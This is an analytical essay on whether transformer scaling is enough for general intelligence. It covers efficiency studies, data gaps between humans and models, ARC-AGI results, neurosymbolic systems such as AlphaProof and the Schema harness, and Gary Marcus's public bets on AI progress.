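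Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed one improvement at a time from a small transformer and found that most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language processing before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain.

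In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of data and model design by training each year's public model recipe on each year's public dataset, from GPT-2's in 2019 to those of 2025. They compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Study |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | Gundlach and colleagues |
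| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Smaller refinements | 2.6× | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Better model recipes, 2019–2025 | 3.7× | Patel and Han |
| Better data, 2019–2025 | 12.0× | Patel and Han |

Both studies suggest that refinements to the transformer have contributed surprisingly little to efficiency, which fits the view that most of the progress came from scale and data. Patel and Han add that this understates the value of the refinements, which was mainly to make larger training runs possible. Better data may also matter less to big models, which can handle more mediocre text.

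The top row of the table counts against the view that architecture no longer matters. One change of design contributed more than everything else in that study combined, though its advantage was modest in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may likewise depend on fundamentally new designs. A critic could reasonably say that the next such design might already exist and look unimpressive because nobody has trained it at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation, that researchers found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up at the time, and that they might have found others with fixed budgets.

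These figures are uncertain, though. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across several orders of magnitude from transformers with at most 29 million weights. Patel and Han's largest runs used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates overall software progress at about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. It attributes much of this to better data, including text generated by stronger models to train weaker ones.

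None of these estimates properly covers reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, and Patel and Han say that much of the progress of the last two years came from this kind of training. It greatly changes how developers train the network but requires only a small change to the network itself.

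### People learn from far less

The most serious remaining objection is that transformers learn from far more data than people do. A person who hears or reads 2,000 words every waking hour takes in about 210 million words by the age of 18. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. More data solves this only where it exists, and there are few recordings of robots clearing tables or of experts doing rare jobs.

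People disagree about how to compare the amount of data that humans and language models learn from. LeCun calculates that a child takes in about as many bytes through the eyes as a language model gets from text, though blind children learn without that visual data. In the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one participant considers whether people get extra practice by replaying memories, and answers that someone who is remembering isn't taking in much that is new. Even by a generous count, humans learn from far fewer words than language models do.

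Results from small models trained only on ARC puzzles suggest that the transformer design is not always the cause of poor scores. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a researcher trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on one consumer graphics card in an hour and a half. The training data came from about 1,000 puzzles and included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the test answers. The model scored 44% on the public evaluation set. GPT-4o, with far more training, had scored 5% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The small model scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

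Its success depended on how the researcher presented the puzzles. The network received each square's position in the grid as separate coordinates. When it received a single running number instead, the score fell to 24%. Removing a vector that identified each puzzle had the same effect. So 20 points came from information about the grid's structure, the kind of built-in knowledge Sutton warned against.

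Learning during the test also helps a great deal. *arc tiny transformer models* describes a transformer with 50 million weights that solved 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with one answer per puzzle. It reached 47.75% with further training on the test puzzles' examples and a choice among 128 candidate answers.

The Tiny Recursive Model, from late 2025, scores about as well as the 67-cent transformer. It repeats its layers and has seven million weights, not counting a large table of vectors for individual puzzles. According to ARC Prize's review of the 2025 contest, the model keeps a draft answer and a set of internal working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. This recursion may not be why it works, since the 67-cent transformer does without it. A third entry, CompressARC, has just 76,000 weights and no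 training before the test. It learns each puzzle from scratch in about 20 minutes, and scored 20%.

These models need few puzzles but a lot of repetition. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the original training recipe takes about 750,000 steps with 768 examples each, or about 576 million examples, nearly all of them altered versions of the same puzzles. Each repetition counts as experience under Chollet's definition, so by his measure these models are still slow learners. They also only solve coloured grids. But they show that a transformer can get a long way on an abstract task without training on internet text, provided that someone chooses the right representation.

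### What experts expect

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey came before most of the results that make the question hard today, such as the 2026 proofs and ARC-AGI-3 scores. Its wording also allows for the middle position, because someone can doubt that scale alone is enough and still expect a transformer with better training to succeed.

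Sutton doesn't take that position. In September 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models imitate people and have no goals of their own in the world. He granted that they use enormous computation, but said they also depend on enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems already lets models learn partly from their own experience, although this training normally stops when a model goes into use.

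Ilya Sutskever, who helped to start the era of scaling at OpenAI, said in November 2025 that this era was giving way to a new age of research, and that models generalise dramatically worse than people. Demis Hassabis said the following month that developers should push scaling as far as it will go. He thought scaling would be at least a key component of general intelligence and might be all of it, but guessed that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed.

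Opinion remains divided in the second half of 2026. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage of data will slow progress but not stop it. In November, LeCun claimed that text alone will never be enough. Both arguments are about data, so neither settles whether the network has to be something other than a transformer.

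## Do tools and symbolic notes prove the critics right?

Many developers leave the transformer as it is and build other programs around it. The strongest systems of 2026 can run code, send proofs to a checker and keep notes in files. Marcus counts these systems as evidence that neural networks need symbols. People who think the transformer is enough reply that the network still does the hard part, and increasingly writes the symbols too.

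In these hybrids, a model can call a symbolic tool, a symbolic program can direct a model, or a model can write its own symbols and reason with them.

### AlphaProof and Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, combines Lean with a transformer that has about three billion weights.

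Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. Lean starts from a = r + r and b = s + s, and the goal is to find a number that gives a + b when added to itself. The network might propose r + s. Lean then replaces the goal with a simpler one, a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), which routine algebra can prove. If the network had proposed r × s instead, the resulting equation would usually be false, and that attempt would have failed.

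The network proposes several steps at each point and estimates how promising each position is. A search program decides which ones to extend, so AlphaProof also has a symbolic program directing the model. When Lean accepts a complete proof, the network trains on it. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean by hand, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Some solutions took up to three days.

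The network generates ideas, and Lean provides a guarantee of correctness that the network can't. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Jeremy Avigad says companies are investing in mathematics because they see this combination as the key to general intelligence.

However, Google's Gemini Deep Think solved problems at the 2025 Olympiad without Lean. Stanford HAI reports that it worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit and earned 35 points, compared with 28 for the two 2024 systems together. Other entrants still used Lean. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five problems, as many as Deep Think solved. Lean remains useful to anyone who has to be sure that a proof is right. Developers can also use it to reward correct proofs during training, so a model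 that works without a checker may have learned from one.

### The software around Claude

Claude Code runs a model inside a loop of ordinary software. The software sends Claude the user's request and a list of tools for actions such as reading a file or running a command. Claude outputs text or a tool call. For a tool call, the software checks that the user allows the action, carries it out, adds the result to the context window and calls Claude again. The loop ends when Claude's output contains no tool call.

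Marcus bases his argument on the leaked source code of Claude Code. He describes a 3,167-line kernel with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels, and says the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised it instantly. In his view, Anthropic wrote these if-then rules because a language model is too erratic for the job. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

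Counting branches can't establish that. A web browser has many branches too, and the ones in Claude Code could be handling permissions and errors while Claude works out how to fix a bug. To support his conclusion, someone would have to run the same model in a much simpler loop and show that it does much worse.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a simple loop can be enough. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a March 2026 agent that scored 50.2% on the public games. It searched its game logs and wrote Python scripts. Strands Agents later gave Claude Opus 5 similarly basic tools and reported 99.95%. The two programs differ in other ways, but the better model probably accounts for much of the gain. The tools also matter, since Opus 5 scored only 30.16% in the standard harness, though on different games.

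Marcus has a stronger case when he says a model that runs code relies on a symbolic system for an important part of the work. A model that uses a calculator for long multiplication gets an exact answer, and developers provide such tools partly because the network is less reliable without them.

### Astra's notation

GPT-6 Astra had no code to run when it played ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, but it could keep notes. It invented a shorthand for them, and ARC Prize published some examples:

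| Astra's note | What it records |
|---|---|
| L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1… | The level, how far a part has turned, and the lengths of the moving parts |
| extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1 | A plan for changing the parts with colours 8 and 10, in order |
| 9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11) | Where to click for each operation |
| Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west | The turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction |

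These notes are very close to what Marcus asked for. "P" works as a variable, (24,20) is its current value, and Astra can update the value after each move. The notes are a small, explicit world model in his sense. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but none as precise and compact.

It isn't clear how much the notation contributed to Astra's best scores, which came when the harness also preserved its private reasoning. ARC Prize can't read that reasoning, which may contain the same shorthand or something different.

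In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, since the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

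Marcus said in September that the key question was how robust Astra's ability to build symbolic models is. ARC Prize's examples aren't enough to tell, because they come from small games with fixed rules, and nobody has reported how often the notes were wrong.

### Writing the rules of a game as a program

The Schema harness makes the symbols compulsory. The model first turns the coloured grid into objects and variables, then writes a program f that predicts what each action will do. If sₜ is the state of the game before move t and aₜ is the action, the program has to satisfy

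f(sₜ, aₜ) = sₜ₊₁

for every move so far. Suppose the program predicts that pressing "right" moves the player one square, but the player slides all the way to a wall. The model must then find a rule that explains this move and all the earlier ones. Once the program fits, the model can use it to try out plans before it makes a move in the real game. ARC-AGI-3 counts only real moves, so these rehearsals are free.

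Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the announcement quoted by the forum commenter westurner. Sol had scored 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI preserved its reasoning but didn't make it write programs. This 57-point gap is the best evidence here for Marcus's view that models need an explicit record of how their world works.

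Schema's scores somewhat overstate its ability, though. Its makers ran each game on a cheaper setting first. If the score was below 80, they reran the game with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better result. They also used public games, which anyone can study while designing a harness.

ARC Prize and Duke University tested Claude Opus 4.6 with an earlier harness, which contained instructions that people had written for a particular game. The model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The people who wrote the harness had done the work that the test is meant to measure. Schema largely avoids this problem because, although people designed the procedure, the model has to discover each game's rules.

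Other developers also found that hand-made help could hinder an agent. Tufa Labs won a prize in this year's contest with an agent that writes code, and Faisal reports that its hand-crafted tools made the results worse. The team credited better base models and the use of images instead. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that writes its own skills and revises its own instructions. It started Pokémon Red and Emerald without hand-crafted tools and reached the early and middle stages about as efficiently as an agent with a harness made for the games.

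A model doesn't always need to write a program of the whole game either. NVIDIA chose not to build its ARC-AGI-3 agent around such a program and had it interact with the games more directly. Strands Agents says this agent scored 100% with Opus 5. A program of the rules helped Sol a great deal, but later systems did at least as well without needing one.

### AlexNot, with no neural network

AlexNot, Case and Danger's puzzle solver, tests the other extreme. It searches for the program that best compresses the examples in an ARC puzzle. In simplified form, it looks for the program with the lowest

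total cost = length of the program + length of the corrections it needs

Writing out a 10-by-10 grid in ten colours takes about 332 bits. Suppose a 10-bit program reproduces all but three squares. Correcting each one takes about 10 bits for its position and colour, bringing the total to about 40. A longer, 25-bit program that gets every square right is better because it needs no corrections. The evolutionary search keeps altering promising programs, and pattern-matchers guide where it looks.

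Case and Danger report that AlexNot takes about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. A person can read all of its reasoning, and it produces several possible answers with different probabilities. Another version recovers differential equations from a few noisy measurements, in fields from physics to business. The transformer discussed in an earlier section learned to predict orbits but never found the law of gravity, while this program produces an equation because it searches for equations.

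AlexNot's 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2 shows that symbols alone can solve some new puzzles. But GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, and people had to write AlexNot's basic knowledge of shapes and movement by hand. A combination of AlexNot and a neural solver scored 31.53%, which supports the critics more. The neural solver had scored 24% by itself in the 2025 contest, although the puzzles weren't the same, so adding AlexNot may have gained several points at almost no cost. This is a good reason to add a symbolic solver, but it doesn't show that one is necessary.

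### What "neurosymbolic" covers

Marcus applies the word "neurosymbolic" to Claude Code, AlphaProof, the protein-folding system AlphaFold and any chatbot that runs code. Case and Danger say the word is deliberately broad, and they sort such systems along a spectrum. The computer scientist Henry Kautz's classification is broader still, with a category that includes ordinary language models because their inputs and outputs are words, which are symbols.

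If running a network inside ordinary software is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the term is too broad to explain why one system is better than another. GPT-2 also ran inside software that turned text into tokens and chose the next one from the network's probabilities, so the term would cover the weak systems of 2019 as well as the strong ones of 2026.

Marcus's 2020 programme was much more specific, and he says only its first step, hybrid architectures, has happened. A system that beat GPT-6.2 because people had given it axioms about space, time and causality would be strong evidence for him, since it would be very hard to attribute its success to scale.

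Astra's notes are weaker evidence because a trained network wrote them. If an ordinary transformer can learn to invent and update variables, Marcus was right that such records are useful, but the network needed no new part to produce them. He can point out that OpenAI hasn't explained how Astra works, so outsiders can't rule out a symbolic component inside it, but he still has no evidence that there is one.

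### Experiments that could decide it

An obvious test is to take the symbolic part away. If the network really needs it, the same model should do much worse without it, and the gap should persist as models improve. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to providing this comparison:

| Model | What it could use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Its own reasoning, preserved | 38.3% on public games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema, with the rules written as a program | 95.35% on public games |
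| GPT-6 Astra | Its own notes only | 62.7% on private games |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its own reasoning, preserved | 99.9% on private games |

The program greatly improved Sol's score. By September, Astra did so well without running any code that a program could hardly have improved its score, so on these games models needed an outside program only temporarily. ARC Prize had expected the best ideas from harnesses to move into the models, as happened with chain of thought, which began as a prompting technique and became part of how developers train reasoning models. Marcus could claim chain of thought as support for his view too, since it consists of written symbols, but he would then be describing something that transformers already do.

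It also matters who designed the symbols. If networks lack structure that only people can provide, a harness full of human knowledge should help on games its designers have never seen. The hand-crafted harness for Opus 4.6 failed that test completely, but the test included only one unfamiliar game. A fair test would use dozens of new games and compare three harnesses with the same model: one with human-written rules, one that makes the model write its own rules, and one with neither.

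In the standard harness, Astra's notes are visible and it has little else to go on, so researchers could also test it by changing "facing west" to "facing east" between moves. If Astra reasons with its notes, it should make the particular mistake that the change implies, or notice that the notes don't match the screen. Replacing "hub" everywhere with a made-up word should make no difference, because a variable's name doesn't matter. In a similar test, Karvonen deleted a piece from a chess network's internal board, and the network's moves changed to match. Repeating the edits to Astra's notes across many games would give an error rate, which is needed to answer Marcus's question about robustness.

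### Marcus's bets

Marcus has put money on some of his predictions. At the end of May 2022, after Elon Musk said that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive by 2029, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that it wouldn't. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, describe how the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others increased the stake. To win, Musk would have needed AI to do at least three of these five things:

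1. Explain what is going on in a film.
2. Answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
5. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Musk never replied, so there was no bet. In April 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any human by about the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake from $1 million to $10 million. Musk's prediction failed, as Marcus had expected. Musk now says that AI will be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he offered another million dollars and again got no response.

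His bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is still open. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, of which AI must be able to do eight by the end of that year:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without making things up; learn almost any new video game within hours |
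| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most accomplished people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, the bet makes financial sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident of winning, while Marcus needs only a 9% chance. A panel of judges will decide, and may count a task as possible even if nobody has tried it, provided it would take no more than about $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work. The tasks can't each need a completely separate system. For the mathematics task, AI has to translate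 all 20 test papers, which may use only results that are in existing formal libraries or can easily be reached from them.

In early 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%. Marcus had also offered Musk a bet, which Musk ignored, that AI would not do more than two of his proposed tasks before 2030. Forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that it would, so they expected that Marcus would have lost that bet.

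Marcus wrote on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks. The judges haven't ruled, and some of the tasks now look much closer to being done than his statement suggests. Astra's games are good evidence for the video-game task, though they are far simpler than most commercial games. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely important enough for the discovery task, but the researcher who announced it found it while working with Claude, and the bet allows little or no human involvement. Claude's earlier partial result had very little human help but was a smaller advance. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so falling short on books, screenplays and discoveries would be enough, even if it does everything else.

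Marcus has done well when betting against other people's deadlines. He also counts the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 among his successes, and quotes a journalist's report that people online had named it "Gary Marcus Day". But the launch was a poor guide to the following year, when GPT-6 Astra got nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3, where its predecessor had scored poorly.

Some of his other predictions are harder to judge. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for general intelligence in December 2025, but he set no test for when that stage would be over. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists his expectation that "pure" language models will still hallucinate in 2029, though other architectures may do better. By his own account, neither Claude Code nor a chatbot that runs code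 is a pure language model. He could therefore explain either result, crediting the added symbols if such a system stops hallucinating and blaming the language model if it doesn't.

The Brundage bet has clear terms but doesn't address this problem either. It lists ten tasks without specifying what kind of system has to do them, so Brundage could win with a network that uses symbolic tools, and Marcus could still say that the tools made the difference.
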